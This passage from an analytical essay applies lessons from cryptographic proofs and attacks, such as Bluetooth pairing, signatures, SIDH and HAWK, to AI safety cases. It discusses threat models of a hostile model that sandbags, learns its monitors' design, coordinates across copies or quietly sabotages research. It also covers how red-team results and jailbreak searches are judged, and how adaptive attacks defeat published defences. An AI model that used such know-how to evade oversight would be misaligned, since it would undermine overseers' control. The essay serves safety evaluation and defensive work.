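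But nothing ensured that the points were on the right curve. *Breaking the Bluetooth Pairing* (Biham and Neumann, 2018) describes an intruder who leaves each $x$ alone and changes each $y$ to zero. The curve is $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, and the formulas for adding points never use $b$, so the device computes as if the altered point belonged to a different curve. On that curve, adding a point with $y = 0$ to itself gives the curve's equivalent of zero. Multiplying the altered point by an even secret number therefore gives zero, and multiplying it by an odd one gives the altered point again. Both secrets are even a quarter of the time, and then both devices derive their key from zero, so the intruder can derive it too. The check numbers still match because no $x$ has changed.

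This simple version succeeds in 25% of pairings. A version where the intruder also intercepts later messages succeeds in 50%. The other half of pairings fail, and most users would presumably then try again. Koblitz and Menezes calculate that if the devices had computed the check number as Lindell's model did, the two displays would have differed with probability 0.999999.

The people behind the standard knew that invalid points were dangerous, because an earlier attack had used them to extract a device's private key. The standard offered manufacturers a choice of defences. One was to verify that every received point lies on the correct curve, which would also have stopped the 2018 attack. Most manufacturers instead chose to change the private key after a few failed pairings, which stops only the earlier attack. Koblitz and Menezes trace many failures to unchecked assumptions of this kind.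 If a protocol description reads "Bob sends Alice a group element", the proof assumes that what he sends is a group element, and nobody notices that Alice never checks.

Fischlin and Sanina, in *Cryptographic Analysis of the Bluetooth Secure Connection Protocol Suite*, found further mismatches. In Lindell's model, each pairing used a fresh secret, but the standard let devices reuse one. The existing proofs also covered one pairing mode at a time, while real devices support several, which an attack called method confusion exploits. The intruder connects to one device in the mode where the user compares numbers and to the other in the mode where the user types a number in. The user copies the number from the first device to the second, which approves both connections to the intruder.

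Because attacks like this rule out the usual security claim for Bluetooth as a whole, Fischlin and Sanina proved a weaker one. Two devices' later connections are secure if no attacker interferes when they first pair and the older, weaker options are off. This theorem is less impressive than Lindell's but more informative for someone deciding whether to rely on Bluetooth, because it covers the protocol suite that devices actually run.

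### A definition that its uses outgrew

An adequate definition can also become inadequate over time. The standard definition of a secure signature, from 1984, requires that nobody can forge a signature that is valid under Alice's public key. It allows an attacker to create his own key under which Alice's existing signature is also valid, which is how the thief claimed Bob's lottery prize. Koblitz and Menezes explain that people in 1984 thought of digital signatures as improved handwritten ones, and nobody has a motive to claim someone else's handwritten signature as his own.

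By 2015 signatures were also used to prove control of a website. Let's Encrypt issues certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Under a draft of its protocol, a website's owner signed some data and placed the signature in a file on the site. The cryptographer David Wong describes an attack on this scheme. An attacker opens a new account, asks for a certificate for the same site, and receives new data to sign. He then constructs an RSA key under which the owner's old signature, still on the site, is also valid for the new data. Let's Encrypt fetches the file, finds that the signature is valid, and concludes that the attacker controls the site.

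Ayer (2015), who discovered the attack, concludes in *Duplicate Signature Key Selection Attack in Let's Encrypt* that users must know exactly what a cryptographic building block guarantees and never rely on more. The developers fixed the protocol before anyone used it in practice. No cryptographer had made a mistake in 1984, so a more careful review at the time would not have helped, but repeating the comparison when signatures acquired a new use would have.

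As a safety margin, the standards could also have required every signer to include the public key in the message. This would have stopped the usual duplicate-signature attacks, even though the 1984 definition gives no reason for the step. Koblitz and Menezes recommend keeping such extra steps. They cite a key agreement protocol from which Krawczyk removed a check that his proof seemed not to need. Earlier designers had added the check to block a known attack, and some versions of the new protocol were vulnerable to it.

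### Questions for an AI threat model

A reviewer of an AI safety argument can start with its description of the system. The description should include whatever runs when the main arrangement does not, such as the older model that takes over during an outage, the old interface that some customers still use, or the employee who approves requests overnight. For each statement of the form "the model's output is X", the reviewer can ask which component checks that it is X. In Bluetooth's case, the description left out a fallback and assumed a property that no component checked.

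If the threat model's description of the adversary leaves any of the following questions open, the argument may be about a model that nobody will run.

1. What does the model want? Suppose the argument assumes a model that wants to copy itself to an outside computer. The safeguards will then concentrate on the ways out. A model that wants to bias the research it helps with can do so through its ordinary work and never touch those safeguards.

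2. What does it know about the safeguards? Cryptographers normally let the adversary know the whole design apart from the secret key. An AI argument that relies on the model's ignorance fails when the model learns the design, perhaps because a description was in its training data or because its job includes maintaining the monitoring software. Nobody need notice that this has happened.

3. What can it remember or leave behind for later? If the argument treats each session as a fresh start, it omits anything the model can build up over many sessions through notes, files or code. Cryptographers made a similar mistake about timing. Their definitions of secure encryption had the attacker hand over a whole message and then see the result. Joux, Martinet and Valette pointed out that a smart card may encrypt block by block, so that the attacker can choose each block after seeing the previous result.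 The chained encryption that TLS used is insecure against an attacker who can do this.

4. Which tools and permissions does it have? A test of what the model will write gives little information about what it can do once it can run programs or spend money. This answer also goes out of date fastest, since adding a tool may take a developer an afternoon.

5. How many attempts does it get? A safeguard that fails 1% of the time sounds strong. Over 100 independent attempts it fails at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, about 63%. Villa and colleagues make a related point about attacks on language models, that an attacker needs only one success, so the number of attempts an attack requires matters more than the share of attempts that work. The threat model should also state whether a failed attempt has consequences. An adversary that can fail unnoticed has as many attempts as it likes.

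6. How many copies run at once, and can they coordinate? Apart from multiplying the risk, copies can do things together that none could do alone. If reviewers examine each copy separately, they may miss a harm to which several copies each contribute a little. If one copy checks another's work, the argument also needs a reason why the two would not cooperate. Halevi and Krawczyk proved a password protocol secure against an attacker who could approach the server only by posing as Alice. Boyarsky then showed that an attacker who watched Alice log in and posed as a second user, Bob, could sometimes learn Alice's password.

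7. Which outcomes count as failure? If the list contains only dramatic harms, such as a theft of the model itself, the argument can succeed while the model quietly ruins the work it was supposed to do.

Most of these questions have no standard answer, and a threat model can assume an adversary with limited abilities. For example, it can assume a single copy with no memory, no tools and ten attempts, as long as this is true of the system in use and someone will notice when it stops being true.

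### Two games for AI systems

The two security games that Villa and colleagues propose for AI systems are the closest thing so far to a formal version of such a list. There are two because an AI system can fail with or without an attacker.

The completeness game has no attacker. The system goes through its rounds of training, an efficient procedure picks a request and its context without access to the trained model, and the system responds. A test $\phi$ then checks whether the response is acceptable, meaning correct, useful and harmless. The system is $p$-complete if, for every such procedure, the response passes with probability at least $p$.

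In the security game an adversary chooses the request and wins if the response fails $\phi$. The analyst grants the adversary its other powers, which can include trying out requests beforehand. A second test excludes trivial victories, such as training the system on the claim that elephants can fly and then asking whether they can. The adversary's advantage is

$$\Pr[\text{adversary wins}] - (1 - p),$$

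which is its success rate minus the failure rate that the completeness game already allows. If a system is 0.98-complete and an adversary makes it fail 30% of the time, the advantage is $0.30 - 0.02 = 0.28$.

Because the advantage is the difference between two failure rates, the second game is meaningless without the first. A system that fails 40% of ordinary requests and 41% of hostile ones gives the adversary an advantage of only 0.01. It is excellent by the security definition, but it fails too often for anyone to use. Readers therefore need to know $p$ to interpret a claim about such an advantage.

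The larger gap is $\phi$, which Villa and colleagues take as given because no algorithm could compute it. For example, a system asked "what is my next meeting?" could reply that it is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless. Harmlessness is even harder to judge, because people disagree about what is harmful. Users, developers and regulators may each want a different $\phi$. Where no regulator steps in, the developer chooses, and if it wants its model to state that elephants can fly, $\phi$ will accept that answer.

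The games specify what the adversary can do but not what counts as winning, so two people could watch the same run and disagree about the result. The developer, who would like the system to pass, may also be the one defining failure, which is awkward for a safety argument. A practical substitute is a list of harms that someone can check, such as money leaving an account or a file disappearing. An argument built on such a list is much easier to examine, but it covers only the harms on the list.

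The games also apply $\phi$ to only one request, its context and one response at a time, so they don't capture harm that builds up over many acceptable-looking responses unless the analyst includes the history in the context. The adversary in these games is always an outsider, so an analyst who suspects the model itself would have to rewrite them. In the rewritten games, the adversary's power to see the model would become the model's knowledge of its safeguards. That knowledge is usually partial, and Villa and colleagues leave partial knowledge out of their games.

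### Adversaries that are too strong

If we answer all these questions by giving the adversary every available power, we may set a standard of security that a useful system can't meet. Villa and colleagues give an example about the privacy of training data. In a standard privacy game, the adversary supplies all the training examples except one and proposes two candidates for the last. A coin toss decides which candidate the system trains on. The adversary then inspects the trained model and guesses which candidate it was trained on. Villa and colleagues argue that a classifier secure in this game can't tell cats from dogs.

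Reversing the labels on $n$ correctly labelled pictures one at a time shows why. If the adversary's advantage is at most $\varepsilon$, each reversal changes the model's chance of calling a new picture a cat by at most $\varepsilon$, so reversing all the labels changes it by at most $n\varepsilon$. With 10,000 pictures and $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, the total change is at most $10^{-5}$. The classifier behaves almost identically whether its labels were all right or all wrong, so it has learned almost nothing from them. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 100, which is no restriction because a probability can't change by more than 1, so a looser requirement leaves room for useful systems. Villa and colleagues prefer to protect only the confidential training examples instead of treating every example as secret.

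A requirement that every useful system fails can't help anyone choose between systems, and a developer under pressure to release something will probably ignore it. Less extreme requirements can still do damage. Koblitz and Menezes criticise "leakage-resilient" protocols, which come with proofs that they stay secure even if an attacker learns, say, half the bits of the secret key. Nobody can guarantee that a real attacker will learn no more than half. Making a protocol leakage-resilient also makes it slower and more complicated, which gives attackers more places to attack and makes practical countermeasures harder to add.

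A defense against one attacker can help another. A device may take longer to process a 1 in its secret key than a 0, which lets an attacker learn about the key by timing the device. Designers add dummy steps to make the times equal, but an attacker who can disturb the hardware can then disrupt one step at a time. If the output stays correct, the step was a dummy and the bit was 0.

With AI, focusing on a very capable imaginary adversary can also lead people to overlook a less capable real one. This happens when the argument relies on the adversary's good judgement, which a less competent model may lack, just as a malfunctioning one does. Suppose a safeguard catches 95% of sabotage attempts, and the argument is that a capable hostile model would not try against such odds. A weaker model that overrates its skill tries anyway, and about fifty out of a thousand attempts succeed. An argument that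 assumed the model would try at every opportunity, and showed that fifty successes would be tolerable, would cover both models.

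## Examining the assumptions that carry the argument

An argument can describe the right system and a realistic adversary and still depend on a false premise. A reviewer can suppose each premise false in turn and see how much the conclusion weakens. If a forger can compute twice as many hashes as the Full Domain Hash proof allowed for, the bound on its success roughly doubles, and the scheme is probably still fine, but if RSA is easy to invert, the proof gives no assurance. The reviewer should spend most of the time on premises that have weak evidence and whose failure would invalidate the conclusion.

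Some of these premises are hard to find because nobody wrote them down. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend adding a "side-claim" to each step of a safety case, stating whatever else must be true for the step to be logically valid. In their invented example, a developer promises to detect any new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. Detection takes one day, revising the safety case takes five, and the shutdown takes one, so the developer meets the deadline only if each stage starts as soon as the previous one ends. Once this assumption is written down, a reviewer can ask who would start the revision if the attack were detected on a Saturday.

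### What makes an assumption good

Once an assumption is stated, it helps to ask whether it is precise, whether anyone could show it to be false, whether people with no stake in it have tried to do so, and whether it does more than restate the conclusion.

Goldreich argues against simply assuming that a scheme is secure. He prefers simple assumptions, and he objects that the specification of a whole system may contradict itself, in which case nothing could meet it. He calls the opposing view the devil's argument: since every proof has to assume something, a designer might as well skip the proof and assume security.

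In *Cryptographic Assumptions* (2016), Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai similarly complained that many recent assumptions were hard to separate from the schemes that relied on them. They wanted cryptographers to prefer hardness assumptions that don't depend on any particular scheme. Mathematicians with no interest in digital signatures tried for centuries to factor large numbers, but hardly anyone outside a project has a reason to test an assumption that its designer wrote to make one proof work.

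Naor made refutability more precise by proposing to grade assumptions by how easily someone could demonstrate that they are false. An assumption gets a good grade if someone can publish random challenges that anyone able to break the assumption could solve, and whose solutions everyone else can check quickly. For example, RSA Laboratories published a list of large numbers in 1991 and offered cash prizes for factoring them.

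An assumption can be precise and refutable and still be false, so it matters how hard people have tried to refute it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues use a method called Assurance 2.0, by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, which weighs evidence $E$ for a claim $C$ by how far it moves a reasonable person's belief. One such measure is

$$P(C \mid E) - P(C).$$

Suppose a reviewer was 95% sure that a model couldn't write a working exploit before seeing the test results, and 97% sure afterward. The test added only two percentage points to the reviewer's confidence, even though the 97% looks reassuring in a report.

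The motives of the people who test an assumption also matter. Barrett, Fox and colleagues mention an outside review that found a missile defence system could launch inadvertently. One participant attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

### How hardness assumptions fail

In 2013 Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry and Shai Halevi proposed the first plausible multilinear map. A multilinear map encodes secret numbers so that anyone can add them, multiply them a limited number of times and test whether the result is zero, but learn nothing else. Cryptographers wanted one partly because it might let them scramble a program so that people could run it without finding out how it works. But no reduction connected the construction to an older problem, so its users had to assume that certain problems about these particular encodings were hard.

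Within about two years, several teams had shown that important assumptions failed, mostly by exploiting the zero test. Jung Hee Cheon and colleagues recovered all the secrets of a rival construction. Its designers repaired it, but other attacks broke the repair within months. These assumptions were weak from the start by Goldwasser and Kalai's standard, because they concerned little besides the constructions themselves. The goal was still reasonable, since Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2020 how to scramble programs under much better-studied assumptions.

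SIDH had a better record before it failed. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed this method of agreeing on a secret key in 2011, and people often described it as resting on the difficulty of finding a secret map, called an isogeny, between two elliptic curves. Nobody has found an efficient general solution to that problem. But each party also had to publish where its map sends certain points, because the other party needed this information to finish the calculation. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used this information and a theorem from 1997 to recover the secret. Their attack took about an hour on an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a version of SIDH that the US standards agency NIST was considering.

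SIDH's security therefore depended on the assumption that the map stays hidden even after the parties publish the points. The assumption was precise enough for anyone to try to refute, and people had tried for eleven years. But it was about SIDH's own messages, so the long history of research on isogenies gave it less support than its users thought.

AI has since made it much easier to try to refute an assumption. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, over two rounds of a NIST contest. Mythos needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack cut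 the expected number of operations needed to recover the secret key from about $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of 67 million. At a billion operations per second, recovering the key would take about five minutes instead of 585 years.

Larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack. Restoring the intended security would mean doubling the key size, which would remove much of the scheme's appeal. When Anthropic published the attack in late July 2026, HAWK was a third-round candidate and nobody had deployed it. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026), from the security vendor Entrust, compares the case to SIKE and reasonably treats both as signs that the contests work, because they exposed the weaknesses before the schemes were widely used.

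HAWK's reviewers had a warning, because earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK would have a faster attack. The researchers left open whether an attacker could do this, and Mythos later found such a symmetry. Anyone grading an assumption can search the literature for similar open questions, where someone has already shown what would refute the assumption.

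Mythos also attacked AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, which has had far more scrutiny since NIST adopted it in 2001. It made the best attack of its kind 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack works only on a version with seven of the ten rounds and requires the attacker to have $2^{105}$ messages of its choice encrypted. The full cipher is unaffected. On their own, these two results would suggest that long scrutiny still gives good protection.

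On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They saw no immediate threat to the public, named no algorithm and withheld their methods. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings before the statement. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the flaw affects a weaker version of elliptic curve cryptography, a method from the 1980s that protects web browsing, messaging and banking apps. The newspaper's sources said Anthropic knew of the flaw by October and OpenAI replicated it in November. It remains unclear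 how severe the flaw is.

If that account is right, anyone who graded the affected assumption in early November would have found decades of failed attacks and no refutation, even though at least one company already had a refutation. Someone who finds a counterexample may have good reasons to keep it secret, even if it is easy to check, so the lack of a public refutation doesn't show that nobody has found one.

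The December case also shows that when many systems depend on one problem, a successful attack can threaten all of them at once. Both companies plan to move their systems to NIST's post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027. They say that these standards rest on different mathematics and that the new weaknesses don't affect them. But Tangermann notes that separate papers from Anthropic have raised concerns about quantum-resistant cryptography, so the replacement assumptions need watching too.

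### The inability argument for cyber misuse

The assumptions in AI safety cases are much newer than these. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks because, even without safeguards, it lacks the necessary ability.

1. Divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Nobody can test a model on a kind of attack that nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks the developer relies on monitoring after release, with a plan for taking the model offline.
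2. For conventional attacks, list combinations of attacker, method and target. For example, a technically minded non-expert might use the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
3. Choose test tasks that stand in for the real activity. These can be "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to find a string hidden in a practice system. The developer sets the pass mark by finding out how well non-experts and apprentices do without the model.
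4. Run the tests in several ways, such as with a person using the model and with the model working as an agent.
5. Show that a low score reflects low ability. It could also come from poor elicitation or from sandbagging.

Goemans and colleagues attach defeaters to these steps. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine the safety case. Testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly. Governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the list of scenarios may have gaps. A hostile state might train the model further on a collection of software flaws that the testers don't have.

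The template also relies on its lists being complete. For instance, it treats poor elicitation and sandbagging as the only important reasons a test might understate what a model can do. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this without evidence, and they regard uncertainty about completeness as perhaps the main challenge for AI safety cases.

To keep the work manageable, a developer may test only the easiest scenarios, assuming that a model that fails these will also fail harder ones. This assumption is less reliable for AI than for people because AI abilities are uneven. The evaluation group METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is routine work for its staff. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. In the same year, Mythos improved on the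 best published attacks on HAWK and on seven-round AES. A developer who ranked these tasks by human difficulty and started with the easiest could have stopped after the evaluation design task and missed the model's ability to improve the attacks.

### How confident the template can make us

Assurance 2.0 has three stages for assessing confidence in a safety case. The developer first builds an argument in which every step is logically valid and the evidence is weighty. Then people inside and outside the company look for defeaters. Finally, someone decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. Until someone refutes or otherwise resolves a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported.

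Only an argument that has passed the logical check gets a number. If its components are independent, the assessor can multiply their probabilities. A more cautious method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried both on the seven-day promise, which has seven components when they count the side-claims. With illustrative probabilities such as 0.6 that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day, multiplication gave a confidence of 0.2 and adding the doubts gave zero. For an overall confidence of 95%, each component needs a probability $p$ with

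$$p^7 = 0.95, \qquad p \approx 0.993.$$

It is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3% sure that executives would switch off a profitable model within a day, and the promise to do so is only a small part of the safety case.

These figures have their own problems. Multiplication assumes that the components are independent, although the same team and budget may be behind several of them. Every extra component also lowers the result, so a developer who spells out more of the argument gets a worse score than one who leaves steps implicit. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise using the numbers to compare arguments and find weak points, and put little trust in the absolute values. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom only one had a positive opinion of such methods and 13 had a negative one.

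Barrett, Fox and colleagues also had 50 simulated experts, all copies of the small language model GPT-4o-mini, estimate how likely each defeater in the template was to hold before any further work to deal with it. Seven of the eight estimates were between 62% and 73%. The exception, at 19%, was that a model schemes its way past the testers' training. The estimates barely changed when the team repeated the exercise, but copies of one model can be consistently wrong. GPT-4o-mini's knowledge also ended in October 2023, so its 19% estimate is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

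### Grading the usual AI assumptions

"The model cannot do the task" can be quite a good assumption. If the developer specifies the task, the tools and the number of attempts, one success refutes it, and in a capture-the-flag exercise anyone can check that success. Its usual weakness is that few people have tried to refute it before release, perhaps only the developer and a few invited testers.

An argument can also assume its own conclusion. Barrett, Fox and colleagues list this circularity among the errors to look for, giving the example of a test whose designers already assumed that AI systems lack the ability being tested. Such designers might set a short time limit because they don't expect the model to get far, and the model's failure would then seem to prove them right. Another error on the list is a change in a term's meaning, as when "uplift" means a large improvement early in the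 argument and a smaller one later.

The assumption that the tests elicited the model's full ability is much weaker, because "full" has no fixed meaning when someone may find a better elicitation method next month. In the AES case, Claude at first wouldn't engage with the problem, and its early reports said that the most-studied cipher in existence had nothing easy left to find. A researcher replied that models tend to think such problems are impossible and so don't try. After a few more encouraging messages and several days of work, the model had an attack better than any published one of its kind. Someone who stopped after the first runs would have honestly but wrongly reported that the model couldn't do it.

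The HAWK work nearly had the same outcome. One AI agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, but a second agent made it work. Nothing suggests that a model was hiding its ability in either case.

Goemans and colleagues suggest countering deliberate underperformance by training the model on examples of successful solutions. This is supposed to prevent the model from holding back, unless its abilities have suddenly jumped. But the method can fail if the examples are poor, or if the model has a better approach that the testers never thought of. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes another approach, used before OpenAI released GPT-5. An AI monitor read the model's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about whether the results could be misleading. Its answers are useful evidence,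 but OpenAI has the largest stake in the result. METR expected the approach to need considerable work as models improved.

The assumption that "the test resembles deployment" does worst of the three. It doesn't specify which resemblances matter, and the clearest refutation would be an accident after release. Volunteers playing attackers in a test may be less determined than real attackers. Real users can add tools the testers didn't have, or spend far more on computing. A developer can improve the assumption by narrowing it, for example by listing the tools, budget, training data and number of attempts in the test and arguing that no real attacker will exceed them by more than a stated factor, which other people can then dispute.

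Goemans and colleagues also recommend conservative pass marks, so that the argument survives if the model is somewhat better in reality than in the test. This is sensible, but the margin has to be larger than the likely error. The AES attack took a billion tokens of output, roughly a billion short pieces of text, and a test that gives a model a thousandth of that may miss by more than a modest margin. (In control arguments the corresponding assumption is that the red team was as strong as the model, which needs evidence of a different kind.)

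### How long an inability claim lasts

When Goemans and colleagues published their template in November 2024, they described threats from AI systems acting autonomously as still speculative. By July 2026, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in almost every piece of software it tried. That same month, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A developer could still use the template for a weaker model, but its main claim stopped being believable for the leading models in less than two years.

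The claim can also become outdated even if the developer doesn't release a new model. Tools, better instructions and further training can all make an existing model more capable, and the developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers in older safety-critical industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. An inability argument needs at least a deadline for repeating the tests.

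METR's figures give a way to estimate one. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the longest horizon among public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Suppose a developer argues that its models are safe because a serious attack would take a skilled person 200 hours. On the current trend, models reach that threshold after

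$$3.6 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{200}{27}\right) \approx 3.6 \times 2.89 \approx 10.4 \text{ months},$$

or around the start of October 2027.

This assumes that the trend will continue for almost three more doublings and that the 27-hour figure is accurate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would shift the date by about a month. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human completion times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would shift the date by $3.6 \times \log_2 2.3$, or 4.3 months, so the threshold could be about six months away or nearly fifteen.

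In the meantime, single measurements can mislead. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and although the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's November figure, on a new and harder set of tasks, was close to the original forecast.

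The calculation also treats success at METR's tasks as a guide to success at an attack. Those tasks are largely software problems with checkable answers, and models have been weaker at work that depends on judgement. If an attack requires a lot of judgement, the claim may hold for longer than ten months. But a 50% success rate may be the wrong threshold for an attacker who can keep trying. A model with a 10% success rate has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts, and models would reach 10% before they reach 50%. Developers also have stronger models in-house than the public ones METR measured, so the claim expires sooner for their internal use. Given this uncertainty, a developer relying on the 200-hour claim should repeat the tests well before six months are up, and again whenever it changes the model or its tools.

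## Judging what a red team's failure to break the system shows

A control argument depends on a red team's failure. The team attacked the safeguards for some weeks, nothing it tried got through, and the developer concludes that the model couldn't get through either. This is the step at which most AI safety arguments leave the pattern of a security proof. If $\mathcal{A}$ contains every adversary with the stated powers, a proof establishes that

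$$\text{for every } A \in \mathcal{A},\ A \text{ fails}.$$

When a red team fails to break a system, it shows that the attacks it tried failed, but it rules out little beyond those attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that there is no way through, while an attacker has to find only one.

Failed attacks still count for something, and how much depends on the strength of the search. Suppose a reviewer thinks beforehand that the system has a usable weakness with probability $q$, and that this red team would find such a weakness with probability $d$. If the team finds nothing, the probability that a weakness exists becomes

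$$\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d) + (1-q)}.$$

If $q = 0.5$, a clean report from a team with $d = 0.9$ lowers the probability to 9%. A clean report from a team with $d = 0.2$ lowers it only to 44%, so that report is very weak evidence of safety. A developer can roughly estimate $q$ from the history of similar safeguards and can try to measure $d$.

### What 300 clean trials establish

Surgeons once had a similar problem. In the 1990s some of them reported series of keyhole operations with no deaths at all, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them how little a short series proves. If a failure has probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

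$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If a system has zero failures in 300 trials, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases to come. Surgery roughly meets these assumptions, since the next patient comes from much the same population as the last 300. But if a red team runs three attacks a hundred times each, its 300 trials give information about only those three attacks.

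The larger problem is that an adversary doesn't pick attacks at random. Let $f(a)$ be the probability that attack $a$ succeeds, and let $D$ be the mix of attacks the testers drew from. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the average of $f(a)$ over $D$, but an adversary who knows the system's weak point succeeds with a probability equal to the maximum of $f(a)$. Suppose one attack in a thousand always works and the rest never do. Then 300 random trials will miss it 74% of the time. The testers will then correctly report an average failure rate below 1%, since the true average is 0.1%, but an adversary who knows which attack works will succeed every time.

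If one attack in a thousand works, even an adversary who guesses at random has a 99.3% chance of succeeding within 5,000 attempts. More generally, after $n$ trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be $3/n$, which would give an adversary with $m$ attempts up to about a $3m/n$ chance of success. To keep that chance below 5%, the testers need $n$ to be at least $60m$, or sixty trials for each attempt the adversary will make. They cannot run that many trials for a model that runs all day in thousands of copies, and the calculation assumes that the adversary learns nothing from its failures.

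### A price of $14,200

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, has applied the rule of three to a real red-team result. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), tested four leading models against jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to produce what its safeguards should block. FAR.AI combined some 60 common techniques into 1,500 candidates and called a candidate universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry. In four of the five fields, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had universal jailbreaks that an attacker could find for about $100 to $600. No candidate was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any field.

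By the rule of three, no successes in 1,500 candidates means that fewer than one candidate in 500 works. FAR.AI combined this limit with the cost of testing candidates and concluded, with 95% confidence, that finding a universal jailbreak for either of the two stronger models would cost an attacker at least $14,200.

That figure applies only to an attacker who draws new candidates from the same source, because one who tried the same 1,500 again would find nothing. It is also an average. If exactly one candidate in 500 works, an attacker has about a 10% chance of finding one among the first 50, at a tenth of the cost. The candidates also share ingredients, so they are not 1,500 independent trials. If they carried only as much information as 60 independent ones, the upper limit on the success rate would be one in 20 and the price would drop below $600. Nobody knows which number between 60 and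 1,500 is right.

FAR.AI presents the price mainly as a way to compare models, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the clean result as "not a certificate of safety". FAR.AI also withheld some attacks from the test. When experts took over from the automatic toolkit, they found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models.

The testing of GPT-5.6 shows how much a red team's result depends on who is searching. OpenAI reports that before launch it used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks and gave four private red teams over a month. It also gave UK AISI unusual access, including the exact wording of its policies and the reasoning of the AI monitor that checks for dangerous answers. In every round, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix each one,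 and UK AISI expects further testing to turn up similar ones. FAR.AI, which did not have that access, found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's fixes may explain part of the difference, but if UK AISI's expectation is right, FAR.AI's result is stronger evidence that its search was limited than that the model is secure.

### Defences that passed their designers' tests

Researchers have been testing defences for machine-learning systems against hostile inputs for more than a decade, and their record suggests a high value for $q$. The early work was about adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier gets them wrong. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted for 2018, all meant to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven of them made the usual attacks fail without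 making the classifier much harder to fool. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly, in several cases reducing accuracy to zero. The two remaining defences held up better, although one kept only 15% accuracy.

Researchers learned to test each defence with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed against that particular defence. The share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Then Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, took thirteen defences from three top conferences and got around every one. They used only known tools, and their attacks were simpler than those the designers had tried. Many designers had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without changing it enough to suit their own. So a report that the testers "used adaptive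 attacks" is weak evidence unless it also explains what they adapted and why.

When attention moved to language models, designers often went back to testing their defences on fixed lists of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, such as an email). Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Against attackers who adapted and had plenty of computing power, the rate rose above 90% for most of the twelve, including one that went from 2% to 96%. The most resistant defence failed about 71% of the time.

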